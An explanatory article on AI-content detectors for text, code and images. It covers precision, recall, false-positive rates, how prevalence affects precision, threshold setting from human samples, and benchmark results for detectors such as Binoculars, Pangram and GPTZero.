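# Precision and recall in AI-content detectors, and how combining detectors can balance them

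## How a detector reaches a verdict, and what precision and recall measure

An AI-content detector is a program that scores how likely a piece of text, computer code, an image or a recording is to be AI-generated. Teachers run detectors on essays, websites run them on product reviews, and researchers run them on large samples of the web. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited, up from almost none before 2022.

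AI-content detectors sometimes flag human work as AI-generated and sometimes miss content that AI made. Many detectors make one of these mistakes far more often than the other. Anyone who wants to balance the two by changing a setting or adding a second detector needs to know how a detector reaches a verdict and how to count its errors.

### From a document to a verdict

*Spotting LLMs With Binoculars* (Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2024) introduces a detector called Binoculars and tests it on a paragraph by GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, which had been asked for a few sentences about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Binoculars split the paragraph into tokens, the words and word fragments that language models work with, and used two closely related models to compute a single score from them. It flags any text that scores below 0.901. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, so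 Binoculars correctly labeled it "AI-generated".

Binoculars flags a text as AI-generated when its score falls below the threshold, whereas most detectors flag scores above it. Otherwise, detectors generally follow the same sequence of input, score, threshold and verdict. The verdict doesn't show how far the score was from the threshold, so a text at 0.90 would have received the same flag as the capybara text at 0.73, despite being almost at the threshold. Whoever sets the threshold chooses it based on how they weigh wrongly flagging human text against missing AI text.

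Other detectors did worse on the same paragraph. DetectGPT, an earlier method, scored it 0.14, just below its threshold of 0.17, and so classified it as human. GPTZero, a commercial service, put the chance of AI authorship at 49.71%, close to even odds.

### Three kinds of detector

Developers build a trained classifier by collecting texts labelled as human or AI and adjusting a neural network until its output separates the two. Open Pangram, which Visokay and colleagues ran on more than five million web pages, is a small open language model (Llama-3.2-3B) trained further for this one task. The detector in *AEyeDE* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) runs a text through a fixed language model and records how heavily the model weights each earlier token while processing the next. It then feeds the resulting grid of numbers, rather than the words, to a small image-recognition network.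 Both detectors give a new text a score, which in AEyeDE is a probability of AI authorship between 0 and 1. Classifiers of this kind tend to do worse on subjects and generators missing from their training examples.

Statistical methods need no labelled examples to compute their score. They measure how predictable a text is to a language model, on the premise that models favour likely words more than people do. The basic quantity is log-perplexity: for each token, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, reverse the sign, and average over the text. High values mean surprising text. On its own this fails for the capybara, because without the prompt the words "capybara" and "astrophysicist" look surprising together, whoever wrote them. Binoculars therefore divides by a baseline:

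score = log-perplexity of the text / log cross-perplexity of the two models

Cross-perplexity measures how unlikely one model's predictions are under the other, averaged over the same text. An odd subject raises both perplexity and cross-perplexity, but their ratio stays low if the actual words are no stranger than a machine's would have been. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar comparison by sampling. It draws alternative tokens at every position (10,000 samples by default), computes their log-probabilities, and reports how many standard deviations the real text's log-probability lies above the average for the alternatives. Machine text typically scores around 3 and human text near 0.

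Some checks look for a watermark or provenance data left by the generator, rather than at style. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible signal inside the content. C2PA metadata is a signed record of origin attached to the file. OpenAI offers a public checker that looks for both in images, audio files and PDFs. A screenshot or a change of file format can remove metadata, so OpenAI added SynthID to its images. It is also introducing a text watermark for ChatGPT users in the European Union to comply with the EU's AI Act.

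A blank result from such a check is only weak evidence that a person made the file. OpenAI says that the file may still have come from its tools if someone stripped the metadata or the watermark degraded, and that its checker does not cover other companies' models. Google's standalone checker, which Kohli (2026) announced in *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, also covers content from industry partners, but Rijo (2026) reported in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* that it covers only four companies.

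### Counting the verdicts

To measure a detector, testers run it on items whose origin they know and sort the verdicts into four boxes.

| | Detector flags the item | Detector passes the item |
|---|---|---|
| AI-generated | true positive (TP) | false negative (FN) |
| Human-made | false positive (FP) | true negative (TN) |

Recall, also called sensitivity or the true-positive rate, is the share of AI-generated items that the detector flags, TP / (TP + FN). The false-positive rate is the share of human-made items that it flags, FP / (FP + TN). Precision is the share of flagged items that are AI-generated, TP / (TP + FP). Recall and the false-positive rate each use counts from a single row of the table, but precision uses counts from both rows, so it depends on the proportion of AI-generated items in the input.

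Filling in the table requires a definition of "AI-generated", and definitions differ. Visokay and colleagues count a page as AI-generated even if a model only revised its text. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, point out that a model may have written a whole text, rephrased a non-native speaker's draft, or corrected the grammar. The same flag on a grammar-corrected essay is a true positive under a broad definition and a false positive under a narrow one.

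At any threshold, a detector has one recall and one false-positive rate, which together are its operating point. Lowering the threshold raises these rates or leaves them unchanged, because the detector still flags every passage it flagged before. The ROC curve joins all the operating points, from the one where the detector flags nothing to the one where it flags everything. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen AI passage scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, which is how Jabarian and Imas define it. The AUC is 1 if every AI passage scores higher than every human one, and random guessing gives 0.5.

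A detector's AUC depends on the texts it is tested on. Bao and colleagues (2023) reported an average AUC of 0.93 for Fast-DetectGPT on text from ChatGPT and GPT-4. In *FIBER*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured an AUC of 0.60 for the same method on 32,000 texts from several domains and generators, which means it ranked about four in ten pairs of human and AI texts in the wrong order.

AUC also averages over parts of the curve that nobody would use. A school, for example, would not use a detector at a setting that falsely accuses a third of its honest students. Hans and colleagues found that AUC was often uncorrelated with recall at false-positive rates below 1%. They preferred to report recall at a fixed false-positive rate, and their detector caught over 90% of ChatGPT samples at a rate of 0.01%. Bao and colleagues reported that Fast-DetectGPT caught 80% of ChatGPT text at a rate of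 1%.

### Why precision depends on prevalence

Precision is the probability that a flagged item is AI-generated, which is what someone who sees a flag wants to know. Calculating it from the two rates also requires the prevalence, which is the share of AI-generated items among all items examined.

Call recall r, the false-positive rate f and the prevalence p. Among N items, pN are AI-generated, and the detector flags rpN of them. The other (1 − p)N are human-made, and the detector flags f(1 − p)N of those. Precision is the correct flags divided by all the flags, and N cancels:

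precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Suppose a detector has a recall of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.02. On 10,000 items it does as follows.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 100 | 98% |
| 24% | 1,920 | 152 | 93% |
| 10% | 800 | 180 | 82% |
| 1% | 80 | 198 | 29% |

The detector is the same in every row. At 1% prevalence, human items outnumber AI items 99 to 1, so the 2% of human items the detector wrongly flags outnumber the 80% of AI items it correctly flags.

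The same formula reads more easily in terms of odds:

precision / (1 − precision) = (r / f) × p / (1 − p)

The factor r / f is the likelihood ratio of a flag, or how many times more likely the detector is to flag AI content than human content. Here the ratio is 40, so a flag turns starting odds of 1 to 99 into odds of 40 to 99, which is the 29% in the table. Substantially higher precision at this prevalence has to come from a lower false-positive rate. Perfect recall, with the false-positive rate still at 0.02, would raise precision only from 29% to 34%. For 90% of flags to be correct, the ratio would have to reach 891, which at a recall of 0.80 requires a false-positive rate of about 0.0009.

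Good commercial detectors come closer to that, though their precision still depends on prevalence. At a threshold of 0.5, Jabarian and Imas found that GPTZero flagged 0.71% of human passages and missed 0.25% of passages from the language model GPT-4.1. Even with these excellent rates, its precision at 1% prevalence is 59%. Pangram, another commercial detector, flagged none of the 1,992 human passages at that threshold. Its true false-positive rate may still be above zero, since a rate of 0.15% would produce no false positives in a sample of that size about one time in twenty. At that rate, its precision at 1% prevalence would be roughly 87%.

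The prevalence of AI text varies a lot, even within the web. Visokay and colleagues put it at 11.6% on the most heavily linked domains and 27.5% on the least linked. They also cite an audit of 186,000 American newspaper articles from summer 2025, which detected AI use in roughly 9%. A lecturer with forty essays has no such estimate and cannot infer the prevalence from the share of essays flagged, because that share includes false positives and leaves out misses. Precision measured on a balanced test set applies to a class in which half of the students used AI, and it is too high if fewer did.

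### What the F1 score hides

Many evaluations compress precision and recall into one number, the F1 score, which is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It stays close to the lower of the two, so a detector cannot get a high F1 by doing well on only one, but it can still get an F1 that looks respectable. On a test set that is half AI and half human text, a program that flags every text without reading it has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, so its F1 is 1 / 1.5, or 0.667.

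Jabarian and Imas tested a detector close to this program, an open classifier built on the RoBERTa language model and trained on output from GPT-2. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 95% of the human passages and missed under 2% of those from GPT-4.1, a much newer model. With human and AI passages in equal numbers, its F1 works out to 0.67. A detector that catches half of all AI text and never flags human writing has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.5 and also an F1 of 0.67. The F1 scores match even though a teacher could act on a flag from the second detector but not on one from the RoBERTa classifier.

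F1 also depends on prevalence. A detector that flags every text has an F1 score of 2p / (1 + p), where p is the prevalence. This score falls to 0.18 at 10% prevalence and 0.02 at 1%. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the make-up of the test set, and even then the operating point is more useful.

### What each error costs

The F1 formula weights false positives and false negatives equally, even though the two errors harm different people in different ways.

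Orion Newby was a first-year student at Adelphi University in New York State when his history instructor reported him for using AI. The detector from Turnitin, a plagiarism-checking company, had rated his essay 100% AI-generated, Newsday reported, and the instructor also thought the essay did not sound like him. Newby denied it and said a tutor had helped him with grammar. He lost his appeal within the university and sued. In January 2026 a judge called the university's finding "without valid basis and devoid of reason" and ordered it to expunge his record, according to Rutgers Bloustein School's *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student* (2026). The ruling did not establish who or what wrote the essay, but if the flag was false, it helped give Newby a disciplinary record that he had to sue to remove.

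The harm from a fake that passes as real usually falls on third parties. After a small earthquake in northwest England in December 2025, a picture spread on social media that appeared to show major damage to a bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains over the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected the structure, and 32 services ran late, 1News (2025) reported. The picture was a fake, probably AI-generated. No detector appears to have examined it and failed, but the case shows the kind of harm a missed fake can cause. A transport minister's written answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), explains that Network Rail treated the image like any other unconfirmed report. A missed fake may do much more harm when nobody can check it with a physical inspection.

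An ensemble is a set of detectors, called base detectors, and a rule that combines their outputs into one verdict. Testers can measure an ensemble's recall, false-positive rate and precision the same way they would a single detector's.

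## Why a single detector favours precision or recall

Whether a detector favours precision or recall depends on its threshold and on what its score measures. What the score measures depends on the examples a classifier learned from, how predictable the content is, and what the developer wanted to catch.

### Training on known generators

A developer can only train a classifier on output from generators that already exist. The classifier often learns to detect a trace those generators leave, such as a regular pattern among neighbouring pixels, because that is the easiest way to tell their output from human work. An image from a newer generator may lack that trace, and without it the classifier scores the image as human.

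In *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models*, Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) found that classifiers trained on images from generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, had learned to recognise the traces those generators leave. The classifiers labelled everything else as real, including fakes from newer kinds of generator. Such a detector has low recall on images from new generators, but its false-positive rate stays low because few real photographs contain those traces.

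The *TextRich* benchmark (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how lopsided a detector's errors can be. It contains 12,095 images in which text matters: receipts, tables, app screenshots, charts, and academic and commercial posters. About half are real, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 generated the rest. Wang and colleagues ran five published detectors on these images without retraining, at a threshold of 0.5.

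| Detector | Generated images caught (of 6,109) | Real images cleared (of 5,986) | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreqNet | 1,022 | 5,936 | 16.7% | 0.8% | 95.3% |
| SPAI | 861 | 5,746 | 14.1% | 4.0% | 78.2% |
| CNNSpot | 743 | 5,926 | 12.2% | 1.0% | 92.5% |
| UnivFD | 484 | 5,604 | 7.9% | 6.4% | 55.9% |
| NPR | 4,962 | 5,797 | 81.2% | 3.2% | 96.3% |

FreqNet, which looks for traces of generation in an image's frequency spectrum, was right in 95% of its flags but missed five in six generated images. A detector that rarely flags human work can still have poor precision if it catches few fakes. Like FreqNet, UnivFD cleared most real images, but it caught so few generated ones that its 382 false alarms made up almost half of its flags.

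The sink explanation does not fit UnivFD or SPAI well. Ojha and colleagues proposed UnivFD to solve the sink problem, and it classifies images using features from a large vision-language model that was not trained to tell real from fake. SPAI learns its spectral patterns from real images alone. The benchmark shows that four of the five detectors lean heavily towards "real" on these images, but not that they all do so for the same reason.

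NPR, which looks for the pixel patterns left when a generator enlarges an image, is the exception. But its recall was close to zero on tables, and moderate JPEG compression reduced it to nearly zero in all six categories. Some of NPR's 81% may also reflect the file format, because the generated images were PNG files and some of the real ones were JPEGs.

Classifiers can also pick up accidental traces of human origin. *Stay-Positive* (Rajan and Lee, 2025) examined image detectors whose training data included WEBP-compressed real photographs but no WEBP-compressed fakes. These detectors became worse at separating new fakes from real photographs as the fakes were more heavily compressed with WEBP. Leaving the compressed photographs out of training reduced the problem. The last step of the network is a weighted sum of features, in which positive weights push the score towards "fake" and negative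 weights push it towards "real". Rajan and Lee retrained this step and replaced every negative weight with zero, so that no feature could count as evidence of a real image. WEBP compression impaired the retrained detectors much less.

In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) tracked the same failure in text detection across model releases. They had 23 language model versions from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba rewrite 4,000 scientific abstracts published before ChatGPT. For each new version, they trained a classifier on the same company's earlier versions and set its threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. The classifier tested on Meta's Llama 4 caught 99.2% of that model's rewrites, while the one tested on Muse-Glimmer, the next Meta model in the study, caught 3.8%.

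In 18 of 20 cases, the classifier still caught more than 85% of the new model's rewrites. The two exceptions were Muse-Glimmer and GPT-5, and only 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites were caught. These two versions also differed most in vocabulary from their nearest predecessors, which fits the idea that the classifiers had learned which words particular models tend to use.

This experiment also shows why detectors tend to lose recall when a new language model appears. A developer who sets the threshold on human writing fixes the false-positive rate for that kind of writing. The new model doesn't change the human abstracts, so any loss in performance must come from missed AI text.

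The commercial detector Pangram also favoured precision in the same study. Version 3.3.2 wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer. Even for Muse-Glimmer, a flag is strong evidence of AI use, with a likelihood ratio of roughly 1,000, though this estimate is uncertain because it rests on a single false flag. The absence of a flag does little to rule out a Muse-Glimmer rewrite.

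Some detectors tend to label unfamiliar content as AI-generated rather than human. The image detector in *SimLBR* draws a tight boundary around real images and treats everything outside it as fake. Code detectors have shown a similar but unintended bias. *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov et al., 2026) trained classifiers on solutions to algorithmic problems in three programming languages, then tested them on other languages and on research code and general software. Some human programs were misclassified as AI-generated by every detector tested, but no AI program was misclassified by all of them.

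Orel and colleagues think the misjudged programs fell outside the range of human code in the training data. The neural classifiers relied on templates common in competitive programming, and explanatory comments, which are frequent in research code, often led them to flag human-written programs as AI-generated. If that is right, when the training examples cover one class too narrowly, a detector tends to assign unfamiliar content to the other class.

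### Predictable people and surprising machines

*From Tokens to Files* (2026) points out that all statistical detectors depend on machine text being more predictable than human text. They therefore flag people who write predictably and miss machine text that is unpredictable.

Formal prose is predictable because its conventions dictate much of the wording. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) cites a 2023 study in which literature reviews were particularly prone to false positives, presumably because they are formulaic. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) tested the effect of style on its own, using more than 100,000 manuscripts that non-native speakers of English had sent to an editing service before ChatGPT existed, each paired with the version a human editor returned. The author and the content stay the same within each pair, so only the style differs.

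Fast-DetectGPT flagged about 25% of the original manuscripts. Much of that comes from the threshold. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a common scale and set the threshold at 0.5, which for Fast-DetectGPT corresponds to a raw score of zero, about where human text normally scores. The effect of professional editing is more informative. It raised Fast-DetectGPT's false-positive rate by five or six percentage points but lowered the rate of MAGE, a trained classifier, by around ten. So the same human editing can make one detector more likely to flag a manuscript and another less likely.

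People writing in a second language often use a smaller vocabulary, which also makes their text predictable. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), which includes the study as a chapter, the detectors misclassified more than half of these essays as AI-generated but correctly classified almost all essays by American eighth-graders. The TOEFL essays that every detector misclassified had lower perplexity than the others.

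That correlation might reflect some other difference between the two groups of writers, so the study also tested the effect of changing the word choices. After ChatGPT enriched the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them, even though a language model had now edited them. After ChatGPT simplified the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them. This is good evidence that predictable wording caused those detectors' errors, but it is less certain how far the finding applies to later products. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), Turnitin replied that its detector showed a significant gap between native and non-native writers only on texts below its 300-word minimum.

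A change of prompt is enough to cause the opposite error, where a detector misses AI text. Essays by ChatGPT-3.5 had notably low perplexity at first, but it rose significantly when the model was told to edit its own text. A detector that measures predictability is more likely to classify text with higher perplexity as human, so its recall falls.

In code, predictability is weak evidence of either human or AI authorship, because the programming language's syntax determines many of the tokens and the task determines many of the rest. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* (2025) reports that detectors based on entropy, the uncertainty of a model's prediction at each token, did about as well as chance on average. On the code collected by Orel and colleagues, Fast-DetectGPT had an F1 score of 45.0, averaged over the human and AI classes, against 45.7 for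 random guessing. The difference between human and AI code appeared once the model was also given a description of the task. A detector normally receives only the finished program, so the paper's method first uses a language model to guess the task.

The problem is most extreme for mathematical proofs. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) removed proofs from papers written before ChatGPT and had language models fill the gaps. They set each detector's threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On LaTeX proofs by the most capable models, Binoculars had a recall of 0.6% and Fast-DetectGPT 1.3%. A classifier that Huang and colleagues trained on such passages had a recall of 94%. The AI proofs therefore contained recognisable traces, but Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, which measure predictability, missed nearly all of the proofs at so strict a threshold.

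### Detectors aimed at different targets

Two detectors can disagree because their developers set out to catch different things, and a tester may use a third definition of AI text. This is clearest with text that a person wrote and a model then polished.

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 published abstracts and on three versions of each produced by the language model Gemini 3 Flash. The abstracts came from chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Of these, 306 dated from 2013 to 2015, before modern language models, and 336 from 2023 to 2025. For the light edit, Gemini was given only the abstract and improved the prose. For the edit with article, it was also given the paper as context. For the new abstract, it wrote one from the body of the paper. Both detectors were run at a threshold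 of 0.5.

| Version | 2013–2015: flagged by Pangram / GPTZero | 2023–2025: flagged by Pangram / GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% / 0% | 14.9% / 8.9% |
| Light edit | 64.4% / 37.6% | 80.1% / 48.5% |
| Edit with article | 80.1% / 45.4% | 82.1% / 51.2% |
| New abstract | 97.4% / 84.3% | 97.3% / 85.1% |

Pangram flagged 80% of the lightly edited recent abstracts, and GPTZero flagged 49%. Pangram's figure represents much higher recall under a rule that forbids any AI rewriting, but a much higher false-positive rate for a journal that allows authors to polish their language with AI.

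The older abstracts make it possible to work out the consequences, since their originals are certainly human. Take the originals, the light edits and the new abstracts from 2013–2015 in equal numbers:

| What counts as AI-generated | Detector | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light edits and new abstracts | Pangram | 81% | 0% | 100% |
| | GPTZero | 61% | 0% | 100% |
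| New abstracts only | Pangram | 97% | 32% | 60% |
| | GPTZero | 84% | 19% | 69% |

The detectors' verdicts are the same in both halves of the table. Under the broad definition, both detectors have perfect precision but incomplete recall. Under the narrow definition, Pangram catches nearly everything, but four in ten of its flags are wrong, and GPTZero is more precise. Moving the threshold hardly helps. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 only reduced the share of light edits that Pangram flagged in the recent set from 85% to 80%.

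The "light" edits went beyond correcting grammar, because the prompt asked for better and more human-sounding prose with at least some changes. The study therefore doesn't show how often detectors would flag text in which AI had corrected only the grammar. Neither detector flagged any original from 2013–2015, which suggests that some of the flagged recent originals involved AI, but nobody knows which. Pangram flagged 2% of the recent originals in chemistry and 27% in theology. Theologians may use AI more, or their prose may look more like a model's.

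The same question of definition arises with code. Orel and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise hybrid code, which a person began and a model rewrote or completed, as a separate category. Their best classifier still labelled 58% of hybrid code as fully AI-generated. Pangram's version 3.3.2 has a separate label for AI-assisted text, but users must still decide whether to count that label as a flag. Nakajima and Mizuno did, which was the choice most favourable to Pangram's recall.

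### The lean changes with the content

None of these causes makes a detector favour the same measure on every kind of text. Li and colleagues, whose benchmark of 32,000 texts gave Fast-DetectGPT an AUC of 0.60, also reported results for each kind. Two of the kinds were scientific writing from arXiv, a repository of research papers, and short stories from a forum for writing prompts. Each had 4,000 human and 4,000 AI texts, and the AI texts in the benchmark came from the same four language models. Because the human and AI texts are equal in number, the false-positive rate can be calculated from the published figures as recall + 1 − 2 × accuracy.

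| Detector | arXiv: recall | arXiv: false-positive rate | Stories: recall | Stories: false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Base | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Likelihood | 0.77 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Rank | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.09 |

RoBERTa-Base, a trained classifier, had a recall of 0.89 on arXiv texts and 0.13 on stories. It also flagged almost as large a share of the human texts on arXiv, so its high recall there doesn't show that it could tell AI texts from human ones. RoBERTa-Large, a bigger classifier, flagged almost nothing on arXiv and about four in five stories, whether a human or an AI had written them. For both detectors, recall and the false-positive rate rose or fell together because the scores of a whole group of texts shifted across the threshold, largely regardless of who wrote them.

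The two statistical methods, Likelihood and Rank, had a more serious problem, because their flags were less informative on stories than on arXiv. Likelihood is log-perplexity with the sign reversed, and Rank is the average position of each token in the model's list of guesses. Rank's flags were rarer on stories, and their likelihood ratio fell from about 4 on arXiv to only 1.3. A different threshold could recover some of the lost recall on stories, but only by flagging more human-written ones.

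Much better detectors show smaller shifts of this kind. In the study by Nakajima and Mizuno, Pangram missed 45% of AI rewrites in the health sciences and 27% in the social sciences. Huang and colleagues found that the newer Pangram 4, going by its own labels, caught 80% of the most capable models' ordinary prose in mathematical papers and 36% of their proofs. In TextRich, the image detector CNNSpot caught over 62% of generated tables but only 12% of generated images overall.

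The labels "high-precision" and "high-recall" therefore apply to a detector only on the kind of content it was tested on, with the generators and definition of AI text used in that test. This matters most when choosing detectors to complement each other. On the arXiv texts, RoBERTa-Base would seem the obvious choice for recall and RoBERTa-Large for precision, but on the stories their roles would be reversed.

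## Moving the threshold of one detector

A detector that misses most AI content, or flags a lot of human writing, may have a badly placed threshold. Moving the threshold takes a batch of human-written samples and an afternoon's work. Adding a second detector takes more work, so an ensemble should have to outperform the single detector with its threshold adjusted.

### Default thresholds in the wrong place

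In *REALIS*, Gushchin, Abud and colleagues (2026) retrained published image detectors on their own image collection and tested them at the default threshold of 0.5. The hardest test set holds 60,000 real images and about 69,000 generated ones, closely matched in subject and quality. On this set, the detector LASTED had an AUC of 0.81 but a recall of 12%. It scored almost every image, real or generated, below 0.5 and flagged fewer than 0.05% of the real ones.

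LASTED's AUC of 0.81 alone shows that it has a better threshold than the default of 0.5. Let g be the largest gap between recall and false-positive rate at any threshold. The ROC curve then lies on or below the line recall = false-positive rate + g, so the area under it is at most 1 − (1 − g)²/2. For that area to be 0.81, g must be at least 0.38. The gap at the default threshold was 0.12, so it must be at least three times as large at some lower threshold.

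EFFORT had the opposite imbalance and flagged 59% of the real images in the same set. A higher threshold would reduce those false positives but also sharply lower recall. EFFORT's AUC was only 0.67 on the part of the set made with open-source generators, so it needs scores that better separate real images from generated ones, whereas LASTED mostly needs a new threshold.

The F1 score at the default threshold does not show this difference. EFFORT had the second-highest F1 of the retrained detectors, but its score of 0.68 was barely above the 0.667 that a program gets by flagging everything when the classes have equal weight. DMID separated real from generated images best, with an AUC of 0.92, but had only the fifth-highest F1. Across all the detectors, the rank correlation between F1 and AUC was 0.35, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 would mean no relation.

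A deliberately chosen threshold can still work poorly. Nourbakhsh and colleagues set thresholds on validation data and then tested Fast-DetectGPT on a set in which the language model Mistral wrote 68% of the texts and people wrote the rest. At the chosen threshold, Fast-DetectGPT flagged every text, for a precision of 68% and an F1 score of 0.81. With the threshold set for a false-positive rate of 1%, it caught 49% of the Mistral texts. Its precision on that mix works out to 99%, but its F1 score falls to 0.66.

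### Setting a threshold from human samples

To set a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate, a tester needs human-made items of the kind the detector will judge that were not used to train it. The tester runs the detector on these items, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold so that the chosen share of them scores above it. Only then does the tester use AI samples, to measure recall at that threshold.

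*IdeaLens* (2026) set a cut-off for each detector using 80,000 human documents, aiming to flag 1% of them. Its detectors give the probability that a person was responsible for a text, and they flag the text if that probability is below the cut-off. The cut-off was 0.605 for ProseLens, which judges the wording, and 0.087 for the version of IdeaLens that reads a whole document and judges where its ideas came from. If both had used a cut-off of 0.5, ProseLens would have flagged fewer texts than intended and IdeaLens would have flagged more.

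With 80,000 documents, chance moves the true rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point, but smaller samples are riskier. Suppose a university has 1,000 old essays and sets the threshold so that exactly ten of them, or 1%, score above it. There is then about a 58% chance that the detector's rate on future essays of the same kind will exceed 1%, because the ten highest scores in one sample only roughly indicate where the highest 1% of all scores begins. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016) demonstrates this problem in a simulation and offers a remedy that works with any detector that gives scores.

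The remedy replaces the observed rate with an exact probability. Call the number of human samples n, the highest acceptable false-positive rate α, and the number of samples above the threshold m. If the scores have no ties, the chance that the true rate exceeds α is the chance of drawing m or fewer from a binomial distribution:

P(true rate > α) = Σ (from i = 0 to m) C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

The tester picks the largest m that keeps this chance below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. For 1,000 essays and a cap of 1%, m is four, so the university should let four of its old essays score above the threshold instead of ten.

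The strictest possible choice is m = 0, with the threshold at the highest human score in the sample. The sum then shrinks to (1 − α)ⁿ, and if even this is larger than δ, the sample is too small to support the cap at all. Solving for n gives the minimum that *A flexible model-free prediction-based framework for feature ranking* (2019) states:

n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

| Cap on the false-positive rate | Human samples needed for 95% confidence |
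|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

*Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) states that this minimum applies to the human samples held back for setting the threshold, not to the training data. With only that many samples, one odd human text with a very high score would push the threshold up and recall down. A larger sample lets the tester leave a few such texts above the threshold.

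A detector advertised as having no false positives in a test of 200 human texts could still have a true false positive rate of 1.8%, the upper end of the usual 95% confidence interval. A detector with that rate would produce no false positives in such a test about one time in forty. In a school that checks 5,000 honest essays a year, it would wrongly flag about 90.

All these figures assume that the samples are independent and resemble the human work the detector will check, and the right threshold can change when the content does. They also assume that the tester counts the right unit, which may be the applicant rather than the essay. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, studied nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's program, each with five essays. They used the essays from before ChatGPT as human samples and wanted fewer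 than 1% of those applicants to have any essay flagged. If the false-positive rate for one essay is f, an applicant with five independent essays has a 1 − (1 − f)⁵ chance of at least one false flag, which is nearly 5f when f is small. At its strictest setting, GPTZero wrongly flagged 0.3% of essays in the 2022 applications, and 1.4% of applicants had at least one essay wrongly flagged.

Two settings stayed under the limit on average over the three years before ChatGPT. GPTZero's "AI" label with high confidence flagged 0.8% of applicants, and Pangram's "AI" label flagged 0.3%. When Isley and colleagues also counted texts that Pangram labelled "mixed", its rate rose to between 6% and 12%, depending on the year. The test didn't require either company's cooperation because the program already had the old essays.

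### Four detectors under the same caps

Comparing products at a shared threshold makes little sense, because each scores text on its own scale. In the later version of their study, Jabarian and Imas add that vendors do not disclose the thresholds behind their own verdicts. They therefore set a maximum false-positive rate, which they call a policy cap, adjusted each detector's threshold to meet it, and compared how much AI text the detectors missed.

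The 1,992 human passages all date from before 2020 and include 1,000 excerpts from novels, 300 news articles, 200 blog posts, 200 Amazon reviews, 192 résumés and 100 restaurant reviews. Each of four language models wrote a counterpart to every passage. The table gives recall on the passages by Claude Opus 4, which were the hardest of the four sets for GPTZero and Originality.ai to detect.

| Detector | Cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
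|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 98.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| Originality.ai | 48.7% | 77.0% | 86.3% |
| GPTZero | 0% | 0% | 97.1% |
| RoBERTa | 0% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

This corpus is too small to properly test the strictest cap, because a single false positive among 1,992 passages gives a rate of 0.05%, which is above the cap. Pangram, Originality.ai and RoBERTa each had that rate at the strictest setting. GPTZero met the cap, but only by flagging nothing. Jabarian and Imas base their conclusion on the 0.5% cap, which they say only Pangram met without losing its ability to catch AI text.

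The thresholds were set on the same passages used to check the caps, so the false positive rates may be higher on new passages. At the 0.5% cap, Pangram flagged ten human passages. The binomial rule would have allowed only four for 95% confidence that its true rate was below 0.5%. With that stricter limit, Pangram's recall would still have been between 98.2% and 99.6%, enough to keep its lead.

Originality.ai is the clearest case of poor recall caused by a misplaced threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, it flagged 0.11% of the human passages and missed 37% of those by Claude Opus 4. When the threshold was set to flag at most 1% of human passages, it missed 14% of the Claude passages, and with a cap of 5% it missed less than 1%. RoBERTa did not work well at any threshold. It flagged 95% of human passages at 0.5, and when the cap brought that down to 10%, it caught only 6% of the passages by GPT-4.1,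 fewer than if it had flagged 10% of passages at random.

### Newer tests of the same products

These results date from August 2025, and the companies have since updated their detectors. The research organisation Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of the three commercial products on 495 human passages by 99 authors. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19, or 4%. Of those, 16 were fiction, which amounts to 10% of the fiction passages. All three caught at least 99% of the AI passages written from a plain prompt. When the language model had five samples of an author's work to imitate, Pangram missed 10% of the resulting passages, GPTZero 11% and Originality.ai 18%.

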